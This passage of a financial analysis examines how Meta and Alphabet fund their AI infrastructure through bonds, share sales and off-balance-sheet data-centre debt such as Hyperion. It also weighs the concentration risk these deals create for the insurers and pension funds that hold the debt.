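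Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026), so it is not short of money today. But its shares fell 7% the day after the results, and it gave no spending forecast for 2027. It also faces costs unrelated to AI. It took a $10 billion charge for a settlement over young people's safety, and it plans to appeal a New Mexico judge's order to pay $25 billion in a privacy case.

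In May, Meta's managers showed the board three scenarios that pointed to raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to the company filing described in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and another $25 billion in April 2026, which took its long-term debt to $83.66 billion by the end of June (Meta, 2026). Orders for the second sale peaked at $96 billion, compared with about $125 billion for the first, and investors wanted a higher margin on nearly all of the April bonds (Bloomberg, *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds*, 2026).

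In late October 2026 Meta announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders. Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026) breaks this down into about $35 billion of ordinary and convertible shares immediately and up to $60 billion of further sales, possibly from early 2027. Meta then increased the ordinary share sale from $22.5 billion to $25 billion, at $625 a share, using forward contracts. Under these contracts, banks sell borrowed shares now and Meta delivers new ones for cash by November 2027 (EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026)). Meta should therefore get roughly $625 a share even if AI shares fall before then.

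Google's parent, Alphabet, raised about $85 billion in June in the largest share sale ever, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway (Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*).

Gerut cites forecasts that technology companies' capital spending will grow by about 52% in 2027. At that rate, Meta's would rise from $140 billion to about $213 billion. If its operating cash flow grew 26% from the third quarter's annual rate, as its revenue just did, it would reach about $165 billion. Meta would then be short by nearly $50 billion in one year, and the $95 billion plan would cover about two such years.

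Meta's shareholders could afford a $95 billion stock sale, which at $625 a share would increase the number of shares by about 6%. The hyperscalers still have a great deal of financial strength, but more of it now depends on investors' willingness to fund them. A sharp fall in demand for AI would weaken that willingness just as the hyperscalers' guarantees and unused leases became expensive.

### Who holds the bonds

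Life insurers and pension funds are natural buyers of debt like Hyperion's because they have to make payments decades from now and the bonds run for about 24 years. PIMCO invests for many such institutions, but there is no public list of who ultimately owns the bonds.

The deal looks reasonable for the lenders when taken alone. The bonds paid 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt, according to invest24, while Meta's own 20-year bonds paid 0.88 points more that month (PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*). The extra 1.37 points come to about $370 million a year on $27 billion, which Meta presumably pays through its rent. If lenders lost 60 cents on the dollar in a default, the extra yield would cover an additional default risk of about 2.3% a year. Some of that yield also compensates lenders for holding privately sold bonds, which are harder to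 resell. The bonds' A+ rating, one step below Meta's own AA-, supports the view that lenders were mostly taking on Meta's credit risk.

Critics compare the deal with the 2008 financial crisis. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that moving debt off balance sheets ignores a lesson of that crisis. The comparison is only partly right, because Hyperion's bondholders cannot demand early repayment. Before 2008, banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles held long-term assets but borrowed for weeks or months at a time, and they collapsed when lenders stopped renewing the loans. The similarity is stronger on losses, which would return to Meta, as they did to many of the banks that set up such vehicles.

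A bigger worry is that many of these deals depend on the same few companies. An insurer with $100 billion of investments and $8 billion of capital to absorb losses might hold $1.5 billion in each of ten AI data centre bonds. If one project failed for its own reasons and the insurer lost 40% of that bond, it would lose $0.6 billion. If an AI slump permanently cut the value of all ten by 20%, it would lose $3 billion, more than a third of its capital. Even if the ten bonds have different issuers, most of them may depend on Meta, Oracle or Nvidia, and the insurer probably owns those companies' ordinary bonds as well.

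KBRA's $3.2 trillion total for such promises doesn't show how much of the related debt insurers and pension funds hold. Hyperion's buyers seem to have been paid fairly for a risk they could analyse. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether an insurer or pension fund that has bought dozens of such deals has also been paid fairly for a risk it could analyse.
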